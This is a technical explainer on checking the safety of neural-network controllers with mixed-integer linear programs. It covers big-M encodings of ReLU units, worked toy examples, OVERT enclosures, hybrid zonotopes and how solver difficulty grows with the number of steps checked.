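# Checking the safety of controllers with mixed-integer linear programs: reachability, solver performance and NP-hardness

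## What does a reachability-based safety check ask about a controller?

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical or simulated system. Examples include a thermostat, an autopilot and the software that keeps a legged robot upright. At regular intervals, the controller turns the system's current state into an action, which helps determine the next state. Reachability analysis means working out every state the system can reach from a given range of starting states. Engineers use it to check safety. If none of the reachable states is dangerous, the controller is safe, at least for those starting states and over the period considered.

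### A cart on a track

Write x(t) for the state at time step t and u(t) for the action. In the simplest useful model the next state is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where the matrix A describes how the system moves if left alone and B describes what the action adds. The controller is a function π, with u(t) = π(x(t)). Put the second equation into the first and no free input remains: once the starting state is fixed, so is everything after it. The controller and the system it steers, taken together like this, form a closed-loop system. When the controller is a neural network, the literature speaks of a neural feedback system or a neural feedback loop.

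The standard toy example is the double integrator, with A = [1 1; 0 1] and B = [0.5; 1]. It amounts to a cart on a straight, frictionless track. The state is a position p and a velocity v, the action is an acceleration, and one step lasts one second:

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) + 0.5 u(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) sets up a version that later papers have reused. The starting set is a rectangle of states in which the cart's position is between 2.5 and 3 and its velocity is between −0.25 and 0.25. The position must stay between −5 and 5 and the velocity between −1 and 1, and all states outside those limits form the unsafe set. The acceleration must also lie between −1 and 1.

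If the cart starts at rest at position 3, accelerations of −1, 0, 0 and 1 take it through positions 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 at velocity −1 and bring it to rest at 0. It reaches the speed limit but doesn't exceed it. If the cart starts from the same position with velocity −0.25, the same first action gives a velocity of −1.25, which is over the limit and therefore unsafe. A sensible controller would choose −0.75 instead. Both starts belong to the starting set, so a controller that handles only the first is not safe.

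### Where neural controllers come from

Many neural controllers are trained to imitate a slower controller. Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every step to find the sequence of actions over the next several steps with the lowest total cost, subject to the equations of motion and the limits. It applies the first action, then repeats the process from the new state. This works well but takes computing time while the machine is running, and Hu and colleagues give saving that time as one reason to replace MPC with a neural network. For the cart, they ran an MPC controller that looked ten steps ahead, collected 2,420 pairs of state and chosen action, and trained a small network to reproduce them. The MPC controller's optimisation problem included the speed limit, but the network learned only from the examples, and that kind of training doesn't force the limit to hold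 between them.

Other controllers come from reinforcement learning, where training adjusts the network by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. In that case, there may be no reference controller to compare the network with. Both kinds of learned controller are used for much more than toy carts. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) mentions aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds robotic manipulation and power systems.

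The networks that matter here are ReLU networks. A ReLU unit (short for rectified linear unit) computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs that number if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is to say max(0, z). A ReLU network is layers of such units, usually with a plain weighted sum at the end. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a neat example with three units, which computes the larger of two numbers a and b as

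ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

With a = 3 and b = 2 this is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

These networks are tractable because they are piecewise linear. For a given pattern of on units (positive input) and off units, every max disappears and the network becomes a single linear formula, valid for all states that produce that pattern. The cart's network has hidden layers of ten and five units, so it has at most 2^15 = 32,768 patterns, and probably far fewer occur. Since the cart's own motion is also linear, the closed-loop system follows one linear formula in each region of states.

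### The reachable set and the safety query

The reachable set R(t) contains every state the closed-loop system can be in after t steps from any permitted starting state. R(0) is the set of permitted starting states, and R(t+1) contains every state the system can reach in one step from a state in R(t).

With the cart's controller switched off (u = 0), the starting rectangle becomes a parallelogram after one second, because the faster states get further. Its corners are (2.25, −0.25), (2.75, −0.25), (3.25, 0.25) and (2.75, 0.25). With the controller on, the network may use different linear formulas in different parts of the rectangle, so each part is stretched and shifted differently, and the result can be a bent shape with dents in it. The starting set can also have separate pieces. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu)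 uses two separate starting boxes for its cart and a star-shaped unsafe region.

A safety query is the question of whether R(t) contains any state in the unsafe set. The horizon, T, is the number of steps to check. If the answer is no at every step up to T, the controller is safe over that horizon.

Definitions share this core but differ slightly. Akinwande and colleagues let the unsafe set change from step to step, allow for disturbances, and also require every trajectory to reach a goal set at some point. Hu and colleagues also set a goal, which is for the cart to be within 0.25 of the origin in both position and velocity after six steps. This requirement is separate from safety, so a controller that just stops the cart near its starting point passes the safety check even if the cart never reaches the goal.

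### Why not just simulate it?

Most engineers test most controllers by simulation. They pick a starting state, run the closed-loop system forward, check whether anything bad happens, and repeat. But even the cart's small rectangle contains uncountably many starting states, and simulation can cover only finitely many of them. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) adds that a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on new inputs.

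One might hope that a dense enough sample would do, since neighbouring states usually behave alike. ReLU networks give little reason to rely on that. Three units are enough to build a spike: for a small width d, the expression

[ReLU(p − c + d) − 2 ReLU(p − c) + ReLU(p − c − d)] / d

equals 1 at position c and 0 everywhere further than d from it. Take d = 0.0001 and add such a spike to the cart's acceleration command. The affected positions make up 0.04% of the starting range, so a thousand simulations from random starts would miss the spike entirely about two times in three. Training may seldom produce anything so extreme, but a thousand clean runs would not reveal whether it had.

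Reachability analysis replaces the single state with a set of states. The tutorial *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes it as having the same effect as exhaustive simulation, done breadth-first. The method moves all possible states forward together, step by step, instead of following one trajectory to its end before starting another. One such computation takes much more work than one simulation.

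If the check passes, the result is a proof that covers every state in the starting set, including those nobody thought to test. The proof applies only to the model, so it doesn't cover a real cart with friction. It also doesn't cover a cart that starts outside the set, such as at position 3.1, or anything that happens after the horizon. If the check fails, an exact method can produce a counterexample, which is a particular starting state whose trajectory enters the unsafe set. A counterexample is often more useful than a proof during development, because anyone can replay it in a simulator and see what went wrong. Li and colleagues also describe training schemes that use counterexamples to guide the next version of the controller.

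### Sound and complete

Many reachability methods compute an outer approximation of R(t), a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain it, because simple shapes are easier to propagate forward in time. If this larger shape stays clear of the unsafe set, so does the true reachable set, and the controller is safe. If it touches the unsafe set, the check is inconclusive. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a loose approximation can cause a system to fail the check even though it meets its specification.

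A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if it always gives a definite answer when allowed to finish. An outer approximation is sound but not complete, since "don't know" is one of its possible results. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "don't know" is sound. By contrast, any failure that simulation finds is real, but simulation can never certify that there are none.

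Liu and colleagues call a method incomplete if it reports a violation where none exists, whereas *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) would call it unsound. The difference is not very important because a false counterexample is easy to expose by simulating it, though a false proof of safety can't be tested this way.

### Linear programs and whole numbers

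An optimisation solver can provide a check that is both sound and complete. A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Solvers handle even large LPs efficiently. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, very often just 0 or 1.

Requiring variables to be integers can change the answer to an LP and make it harder to find. For example, if a and b can take any values between 0 and 1, subject to 2a + 2b ≤ 3, the maximum of a + b is 1.5. If a and b must each be 0 or 1, the maximum is 1, and rounding the LP's solution does not reliably find it. With k such variables, there are 2^k combinations to consider, at least in principle.

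A ReLU network calls for integer variables because each unit is either on or off. A 0-or-1 variable records which, and a few linear inequalities, usually the big-M encoding, tie it to the unit's input and output. The cart's motion is already linear. The safety query therefore becomes a search for values of all these variables that satisfy the constraints and put the cart in the unsafe set at step t. Any solution includes the starting state of a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the system is safe at that step. Zhang and Xu formulate one MILP for each step up to the horizon and show that the resulting condition holds if and only if the trajectories avoid the unsafe region, so in principle the method introduces no approximation error.

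### Hard in theory, fast on the cart

Solving MILPs, however, is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size). A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, which means that no algorithm solves all its instances in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-hard, so the difficulty remains even for MILPs that come from neural networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) builds hard cases by turning logic formulas into networks, with four units for each clause.

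NP-hard does not mean "takes exponential time", although people often use it that way. The claim that the logic problem SAT needs exponential time in the worst case was a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Its refutation does not change which problems are NP-hard. The algorithm that refutes it is no help in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that would fit in the memory of any computer.

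Researchers have had good reason to be pessimistic about exact checks. Everett and colleagues call the exact computation of reachable sets intractable for systems like the cart with its network, and use approximations instead. Akinwande and colleagues write that MILP encodings "do not scale to large networks". Yet Zhang and Xu computed exact reachable sets for the same cart and network that Everett's group had used. They acknowledge that MILPs are NP-hard in general, but recommend commercial solvers such as Gurobi for their "promising performance". After the reachable sets had been computed, Gurobi took 0.016 seconds to settle the safety queries over a two-step horizon. The worst-case theorem and the short solve time for one small cart don't contradict each other, but it is far from obvious which of them someone with a different controller should plan around.

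## How is such a check written as a mixed-integer linear program?

Much of a safety query is already linear. Four inequalities describe the cart's starting rectangle, two equations describe its motion, and the last layer of its network is a weighted sum. Only the ReLU units are nonlinear, and each needs at most one 0-or-1 variable.

### One ReLU unit

Let z be the unit's input and y its output, so that y = max(0, z). The larger of two numbers is at least as large as both of them, and equal to one of them. The first half of that statement is linear:

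y ≥ z

y ≥ 0

These inequalities stop y from being too small but not from being too large. If z is 1, both y = 1 and y = 50 satisfy them. Linear inequalities in y and z alone cannot express the remaining condition, that y equals either z or 0. The unit turns −1 into 0 and 1 into 1, and any linear inequality that holds for both of those pairs also holds for their midpoint, an input of 0 with an output of 0.5. But a ReLU unit with an input of 0 outputs 0.

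The way round this is to add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and a constant M at least as large as z can ever get in either direction:

y ≤ z + M(1 − δ)

y ≤ Mδ

Setting δ = 1 gives the unit's "on" piece. The first new inequality becomes y ≤ z, and since y ≥ z as well, y = z. The output y can't be negative, so δ can be 1 only when z ≥ 0. The second inequality becomes y ≤ M, which has no effect because z never exceeds M.

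Setting δ = 0 gives the "off" piece. The second inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The first becomes y ≤ z + M, which has no effect because z is never below −M. When z = 0, both values of δ are allowed, but they give the same output.

This is the big-M encoding. M's only job is to make an inequality irrelevant when δ has the wrong value for it, and the two inequalities needn't share the same constant. If z always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

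y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

y ≤ uδ

do the same work. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, give the condition for validity: the lower constant must be no higher than the smallest input the unit can receive, and the upper constant no lower than the largest. Every choice that meets this condition describes the same function, although the choice can make a large difference to how long the solver takes.

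The way to find such constants that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which adds the smallest possible values of the terms in the weighted sum to get a lower bound and the largest to get an upper bound. If z = 2a − 3b + 1, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, then z lies between −5 and 3. A unit whose input is never positive always outputs 0, and one whose input is never negative outputs that input unchanged. In both cases a single equation replaces the four inequalities and δ disappears, so only the unstable units, whose input can have either sign, need a 0-or-1 variable.

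### The whole query

Encoding a network means writing these constraints for every unit, where z is the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Once the input is fixed, the constraints determine each layer's outputs in turn, ending with the action.

Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, assemble the n-step query from four groups of constraints:

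- linear inequalities that place x(0) in the starting set
- n copies of the network, one for each step, which tie the action u(t) to the state x(t)
- n copies of the dynamics, which tie x(t+1) to x(t) and u(t)
- linear inequalities that place x(n) in the unsafe set

Each copy of the network has its own δ variables, because a unit may be on at one step and off at the next. The program contains all the steps, so the solver searches for an entire trajectory that satisfies all the constraints, rather than simulating the system forward from a chosen start.

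The cart's unsafe states lie outside a rectangle, which is another either/or condition because the cart can be too far left, too far right, or too fast in either direction. One can write a separate program for each of the four sides or add 0-or-1 variables that select a side. Solvers also don't accept strict inequalities, so "faster than 1" has to become "at least 1" or "at least 1 plus a small margin". With "at least 1", a cart that only touches the speed limit, like the one that started at rest at position 3, counts as a violation.

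Akintunde and colleagues prove that the program has a solution if and only if some permitted starting state leads to the unsafe set in exactly n steps. They call it a linear program, although it contains binary variables. Their δ is 1 when a unit is off.

If the unsafe set is reachable in n steps, some trajectory of the closed-loop system leads there from a starting state. The states, actions and unit outputs along this trajectory satisfy all the constraints when δ is 1 for units with positive input and 0 for the rest, because each constraint holds for the system's actual behavior. So if the program has no solution, no such trajectory exists, which makes the check sound.

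Conversely, if the solver returns a solution, its x(0) must be a permitted starting state. Given x(0), the network constraints allow only one value for u(0), the action the controller would choose, and the dynamics then allow only one value for x(1). Repeating this argument n times shows that the system would actually pass through the states in the solution, and the last group of constraints puts x(n) in the unsafe set. The check is therefore complete, meaning that it raises no false alarms and that a solver that runs to the end always gives a definite answer.

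The five-step query checks only the state at step 5, so a system that enters the unsafe set at step 3 and has left it by step 5 passes. A check over a horizon therefore has to cover every step up to the end of that horizon.

The same constraints can also be used to bound the reachable set. Without the unsafe set, the solver can compute the smallest and largest value of each state variable at step n, and these values form a box around the reachable set. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) implements both this method and the direct query that includes the unsafe set. The box shows where the system goes, but because it is an outer approximation, it can be inconclusive in cases where the direct query proves safety.

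### A toy system

A one-dimensional example is small enough to write out in full. The state x starts anywhere between −1 and 2. The controller is a single ReLU unit followed by a weight, u = −1.5 ReLU(x), and the next state is x' = x + u. States at or below −1.2 are unsafe. The one-step query, with M = 10, is:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 2

y ≥ x

y ≥ 0

y ≤ x + 10(1 − δ)

y ≤ 10δ

δ is 0 or 1

u = −1.5y

x' = x + u

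x' ≤ −1.2

The unit's input is x itself, so its exact bounds are −1 and 2. Using them changes only the fourth and fifth lines:

y ≤ x + (1 − δ)

y ≤ 2δ

We can work out this toy example by hand. If x is negative, the controller does nothing and x' = x, which lies between −1 and 0. If x is between 0 and 2, then x' = x − 1.5x = −0.5x, which also lies between −1 and 0. The possible next states therefore fill the interval from −1 to 0. None reaches −1.2, so the system is safe after one step and neither version of the program has a solution.

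In the second step, every state is between −1 and 0, so the unit is stable because it is always off. Its second copy reduces to y = 0 with no δ, and the state does not change.

Choosing M too large affects only the solver's work, at least in exact arithmetic, but choosing it too small can produce a false proof of safety. Suppose the controller were u = −2 ReLU(x). The state x = 2 would then go to −2, which is inside the unsafe set. With M = 1, the on piece would require y = x and y ≤ 1, which would exclude every starting state above 1 from the program. The remaining states go no lower than −1, which is outside the unsafe set, so the solver would find no solution and a user could wrongly conclude that the controller is safe.

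### What else fits

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, call a function MILP-representable if linear constraints in continuous and 0-or-1 variables can describe it exactly. They prove that feeding the output of one such function into another gives a function that is also MILP-representable, by putting both sets of constraints in the same program and setting the output variable of the first equal to the input variable of the second. One can therefore add components to the closed-loop system without reformulating the rest.

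The maximum of two numbers is an easy addition, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Saturation is another. Real actuators have limits, and if a controller asks for more than the limit, it gets the limit. Schwan and colleagues write the act of clipping a command u to the range from a to b with two ReLU units:

b − ReLU(b − a − ReLU(u − a))

If the limits are −1 and 1 and the command is 3, the inner unit outputs 4. The outer unit then receives −2 and outputs 0, so the result is 1.

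Many systems follow different equations in different conditions. Akintunde and colleagues describe a cart on a track of length 10 that stops dead if it reaches either end. Bemporad, in *Hybrid Models for Analysis and Control Design*, a set of lecture slides, works through a rule of this type:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) if x(t) ≥ 0

x(t+1) = −0.8x(t) + u(t) if x(t) < 0

Let δ be 1 when x(t) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Both cases then become x(t+1) = 1.6δx(t) − 0.8x(t) + u(t). The product δx(t) isn't linear, but δ has only two possible values, so a new variable w can replace it. If x(t) stays between −10 and 10, these inequalities make w equal to x(t) when δ = 1 and to 0 when δ = 0:

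−10δ ≤ w ≤ 10δ

x(t) − 10(1 − δ) ≤ w ≤ x(t) + 10(1 − δ)

Two more inequalities tie δ to the sign of x(t). Because the program can't contain strict inequalities, Bemporad replaces x(t) < 0 with x(t) ≤ −ε for a small positive ε. States between −ε and 0 then belong to neither case, so a safety check would miss any trajectory that passes through them. Setting ε to 0 removes this gap, and for this rule it introduces no error because both formulas agree at x(t) = 0. If a rule's formulas differ at the boundary, the solver can use either one there, which might produce a false alarm but can't make the check miss a real violation.

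More surprisingly, linear MPC fits as well, even though its actions come from an optimisation and not from a formula. Take a very small version. The state determines a desired acceleration r, and the controller picks the u that minimises ½(u − r)² subject to u ≤ 1. A value of u is the minimiser exactly when there is a number λ, called a multiplier, that meets these optimality conditions:

u − r + λ = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and u ≤ 1

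either λ = 0 or u = 1

If r = 0.4, then u = 0.4 and λ = 0. If r = 3, the limit applies, so u = 1 and λ = 2. The first line is linear, and the either/or takes one more binary variable β:

λ ≤ Mβ

1 − u ≤ M(1 − β)

Any solution of these constraints contains the action that MPC would choose, so the solver doesn't need to solve a nested optimisation problem. Schwan and colleagues prove that this works whenever the controller's problem has a strictly convex quadratic objective and linear constraints and can be solved from every state considered. M is hard to choose for the multipliers because, unlike accelerations, which have physical limits, they have no obvious range. Schwan and colleagues therefore compute suitable constants by solving extra linear programs.

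When one program encodes both a neural network and the MPC controller it was trained to imitate, the solver can search for the state where their outputs differ most. Schwan and colleagues use that worst-case difference to establish whether the network stabilises the system.

### Smooth dynamics

A mixed-integer linear program can't exactly represent sines, exponentials or products of two continuous variables, and most real machines involve some of these. The equations of motion of a pendulum contain the sine of its angle, and those of a car contain its speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. Controllers with smooth tanh or sigmoid units in place of ReLU can't be represented exactly either. Piecewise-linear functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, but if the program simply replaces the real function with a close approximation, its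 result no longer proves that the real system is safe. Sidrane and colleagues make this objection to models fitted to data, since the original system may have a counterexample even when the fitted model has none.

The OVERT method instead encloses the true function between two piecewise-linear functions, one never below it and the other never above it. OVERT first breaks the dynamics into functions of a single variable. For example, it breaks up sin(x² + y − log z) by introducing new variables for x², log z, the sum inside the brackets and the sine of that sum. It turns multiplication into addition by taking logarithms, after a shift that makes the factors positive.

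OVERT then bounds each curved function from above and below. Where a function curves upwards, a straight line between two points on its graph (a secant) lies above it and a tangent lies below. The reverse is true where it curves downwards, so OVERT splits a function like the sine wherever its curvature changes direction. A numerical routine chooses the points to minimize the area between the curve and the bound. An error in that routine can make the bound looser but not invalid, because a secant is a valid bound whichever points on the curve it joins. OVERT also moves both bounds slightly outwards to allow for rounding.

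Take x² for x between 0 and 2. The secant between the ends is 2x and the tangent at the midpoint is 2x − 1, so the program gets a new variable v in place of x², with

2x − 1 ≤ v ≤ 2x.

Suppose the next state is x' = x² − x and states at or below −0.5 are unsafe. The next state is never below −0.25, so the system is safe. But the program replaces x² with a variable v, so x' = v − x, and the solver can choose x = 0 and v = −1, which gives x' = −1. This is a spurious counterexample, which can be detected by running the real system from x = 0 and seeing that the next state is 0.

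Now split the range at 1 and use a tangent at the middle of each half:

v ≥ x − 0.25

v ≥ 3x − 2.25

The smallest possible x' is now −0.25, and the check succeeds. For this function, halving the width of the pieces cuts the gap between the bounds to a quarter.

With an enclosure, only one direction of the theorem of Akintunde and colleagues still holds. The true value of x² always lies between its bounds, so every real trajectory is still a solution of the program. The check is therefore still sound, meaning that if the program has no solution, the system is safe. But v can take values that x² doesn't, so a solution may not be a real trajectory. If the solver finds a solution that fails on replay, the question remains open, so the check is not complete. The usual remedy is to refine the enclosure. This will eventually prove safety if the system is safe by some margin, but finer enclosures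 generally need more 0-or-1 variables. In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough pieces to keep the relative error below 2%.

The sine of an angle is easy to enclose tightly if the angle lies in a narrow range, but in a check over several steps, the range at each step depends on the steps before it. OVERT therefore computes a box around the reachable states one step at a time and uses each box only to decide where the next enclosure must hold.

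*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, OvertPoly, which keeps OVERT's bounds for functions of one variable but handles products without logarithms. It combines the bounds of the two factors over a grid of points. It can also tighten the result with inequalities that follow from the factors' upper and lower limits. For instance, if x is at least a and y is at least c, then (x − a)(y − c) can't be negative, so xy ≥ ay + cx − ac, where the right-hand side is linear. Three similar inequalities, from the other combinations of limits, complete the enclosure of the product.

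In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues treat tanh and sigmoid units in much the same way. They approximate the curve with several straight pieces, add an error margin to each, and assign each piece a 0-or-1 variable. Exactly one of these variables must be 1.

### Where the encoding came from

The translation of logical statements into integer inequalities predates its use on neural networks. Bemporad's slides cite work on it by Glover in 1975 and Williams in 1977. Control engineers adopted the technique for machines that combine physics with switches and rules. *Control of systems integrating logic, dynamics, and constraints* (Bemporad and Morari, 1999) introduced mixed logical dynamical systems, which consist of linear equations of motion together with linear inequalities in real and integer variables. Bemporad and Morari published *Verification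 of hybrid systems via mathematical programming* the same year. *On Hybrid Systems and Closed-Loop MPC Systems* (Bemporad, Heemels and De Schutter, 2002) then related systems under linear MPC to this family of models.

Several groups took the step to ReLU networks at about the same time in 2017. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, encoded a network on its own, without a system for it to control. Dutta and colleagues mention a similar encoding by Tjeng and Tedrake, who were studying the robustness of image classifiers, and describe the underlying trick as standard in optimisation. A year later, Akintunde and colleagues, including Lomuscio and Maganti, encoded a network together with the system it controls. Their tool, NSVerify, takes a network, a model of its environment and a number of steps, writes the program and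 passes it to Gurobi. They knew of no other tool at the time that could check such a system over several steps.

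## Why is there one program per time step, and how large does each become?

Each query covers a single step, so checking a horizon of T steps takes T queries. Zhang and Xu also end up with T programs, but they first compute each reachable set explicitly and then compare it with the unsafe set. To do this exactly, they use hybrid zonotopes, which can compactly represent sets with dents and gaps.

### Sets with gaps

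A zonotope is a set described by a centre and some vectors called generators. Every point in it is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. In one dimension, the zonotope with centre 3 and generator 2 is the interval from 1 to 5. In two dimensions, zonotopes are symmetric shapes such as parallelograms and hexagons. If the factors must also satisfy some linear equations, the set is a constrained zonotope, which can be any bounded convex shape with flat sides. A hybrid zonotope adds binary factors, which must be exactly −1 or 1. Bird and colleagues introduced it in *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021), for the mixed logical dynamical systems of Bemporad and Morari.

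The formula x = 0.5ξ + 2β, where ξ is between −1 and 1 and the binary factor β is −1 or 1, describes two separate intervals. When β = −1, x runs from −2.5 to −1.5, and when β = 1, it runs from 1.5 to 2.5. A set with k binary factors can have up to 2^k convex pieces, though the equations may leave many of them empty. Each binary factor is a 0-or-1 variable δ rescaled by β = 2δ − 1.

The method needs three operations, and all of them give another hybrid zonotope without any approximation.

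A linear map changes the centre and the generators but not the factors. For example, mapping x to 1 − 0.5x turns the set above into 1 − 0.25ξ − β, which is the union of the intervals [−0.25, 0.25] and [1.75, 2.25].

The intersection of two sets keeps the factors of both and adds an equation that requires them to describe the same point. For example, the interval from 2 to 4 can be written as 3 + η, so intersecting it with the original set adds the equation 0.5ξ + 2β = 3 + η. With β = −1 the equation has no solution, because the left side is at most −1.5 and the right side is at least 2. With β = 1, ξ must be at least 0, so the intersection runs from 2 to 2.5.

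The union of two sets keeps the binary factors of both and adds one more, which selects between the sets. Extra equations fix the factors of the set that is not selected.

### From the starting set to T programs

Zhang and Xu pass the starting set through the network one layer at a time, applying the weighted sums as linear maps. For each unit, they compute the smallest and largest input over the set. A stable unit needs at most one more linear map. For an unstable unit, they split the set where the input is zero, set the unit's coordinate to 0 in the negative part, and take the union of the two parts.

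The next step combines the controller's actions with the dynamics, and it must pair each action with the state that produces it. In the toy system used earlier, x starts between −1 and 2, u = −1.5 ReLU(x), and states at or below −1.2 are unsafe. The actions range from −3 to 0. Adding every possible action to every possible state gives the interval from −4 to 2, which overlaps the unsafe set. This is a false alarm, because the true next states lie between −1 and 0. It comes from impossible pairs, such as the state −1 with the action −3, which the controller takes only at x = 2. Zhang and Xu avoid such pairs by writing the state and the action in terms of the same factors, so that fixing the factors fixes both.

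The result is the exact set R(1), and repeating the procedure gives R(2), R(3) and so on. The system is safe at step t if the intersection of R(t) with the unsafe set is empty. To test this, Zhang and Xu replace the limits on the continuous factors with a requirement that each lie between −r and r, and have the solver find the smallest r for which the equations have a solution. If this minimum is 1 or less, all the factors are within their original limits and the two sets share a point. If it is more than 1, or the equations have no solution at all, the sets don't meet. With r as a variable, the problem is still linear apart from the binaries.

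In the toy system, R(1) is the interval from −1 to 0, which in its simplest form is −0.5 + 0.5ξ. Zonotopes are bounded, so the unsafe set needs a lower end as well. Say it runs from −3 to −1.2, or −2.1 + 0.9η. A common point requires

−0.5 + 0.5ξ = −2.1 + 0.9η.

The best solution has ξ = −8/7 and η = 8/7. The minimum is about 1.14, so the system is safe at this step. If the unsafe set reached up to −0.8 instead, the minimum would be 0.875, and the overlap from −1 to −0.8 would be a real violation.

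The method solves one such program for each step from 1 to T, plus two more MILPs for each unit whose exact input range it computes, one for the minimum and one for the maximum. Zhang and Xu (2026) later wrote in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* that computing exact ranges quickly becomes intractable for wide layers. They instead use CROWN, a fast method that gives valid but looser ranges. Looser ranges can add unnecessary binary variables, but the reachable set remains exact.

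Before hybrid zonotopes, Zhang and Xu kept a list of convex pieces, as other groups had done with a similar representation called star sets. Each unstable unit can split every piece on the list in two, and the safety check then solves many linear programs at each step instead of one MILP. On the cart, the single MILP was faster. The MILP still represents the pieces, as combinations of binary values, and in the worst case the solver has to go through them, but it may be able to rule out many at once.

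### How the binaries multiply

The program for step t contains the binary variables for every step up to t. In the big-M encoding, that means one binary variable for each unstable unit at each of those steps.

Zhang and Xu's original construction needs far more. When an unstable unit cuts a set with n binaries in two, both parts inherit all n of them. The union keeps both copies and adds a switch, which makes 2n + 1. Starting from none, successive units bring the total to 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and ten units bring it to 1,023. The next step starts from there. For a network in which ten units are unstable at every step, the totals are:

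| Steps | Original construction | One binary per unstable unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,073,741,823 | 30 |

Zhang and Xu acknowledge the exponential growth and describe it as a trade-off for accuracy. Much of the growth is duplication, since ten units can produce at most 1,024 on-off patterns, and ten binary variables are enough to label them all. They could still handle the cart over two steps, presumably because few units in its network were unstable over such a small starting set.

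Two groups removed the exponential growth in 2023. In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) started with the graph of a single unit, which is the set of all its input-output pairs. This graph is two line segments that meet at the origin, and a hybrid zonotope with one binary describes it exactly. They placed the graphs of all the units side by side and added equations to connect each layer's inputs to the previous layer's outputs. A network with N units needs N binaries, 4N continuous factors and 3N equations. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the same count. After k steps, the reachable set has kN more binaries than the starting set.

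*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) fixes the original method in much the same way, with six continuous factors and five equations per unit. The original method applied the union to the whole set, so it copied everything built up to that point. Both newer versions avoid this by applying the union only to the two segments of one unit, which have no binaries to copy, and attaching the result by intersection.

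This gives hybrid zonotopes the same number of binary variables as the big-M encoding. Ortiz and colleagues point out that hybrid zonotopes still have one practical advantage, which is that the representation of the network stays valid when the starting set changes. An engineer can therefore build it once over a large region and reuse it.

Even when the number of binaries grows only linearly with the number of steps, it can be a poor guide to how complicated the reachable set is. Ortiz and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of eight and four units to control the cart and followed it for five steps. The set describing the whole trajectory had 60 binaries, which allow about 10^18 combinations. Only eight satisfied the equations, so the starting rectangle splits into eight regions, and within each region the controller follows a single sequence of linear formulas. For a 40-unit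 network trained to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂), 829 of about a trillion combinations satisfied the equations.

### Running backwards, and other kinds of network

The same sets can also be used to find the backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead to the unsafe set in a given number of steps. Zhang and colleagues compute it exactly for linear dynamics with a ReLU controller. They build the graph of the controller over a chosen domain and add equations that put the next state in the unsafe set. This gives all the counterexamples, whereas an ordinary check gives only one. For nonlinear dynamics, *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) gives an outer approximation and a procedure to refine it.

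Computing reachable sets backward is likely to require more binary variables than computing them forward. A forward computation begins with the starting set, which is usually small, but a backward one needs a domain chosen in advance, often the whole state space, and more units are likely to be unstable over a larger region. Zhang and Xu therefore recommend the forward direction for proving safety. If the proof fails, they suggest computing backward sets to find which starting states caused the failure.

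Their 2026 paper extends the method to recurrent networks, whose units also receive values remembered from the previous step. A remembered value and a new input must come from the same starting state, so the method again makes the two share their factors to rule out impossible pairs. The authors say that their method does not unroll the network, but the binaries still accumulate over time. In an example with two carts joined by springs and dampers, one recurrent network modelled the carts and another controlled them. The sets for steps 2 to 5 needed 3, 5, 6 and 9 binaries. These numbers are small for two networks with twelve memory units between them because most units were stable over the starting set. The guarantee applies to the fitted model and doesn't extend to the carts themselves.

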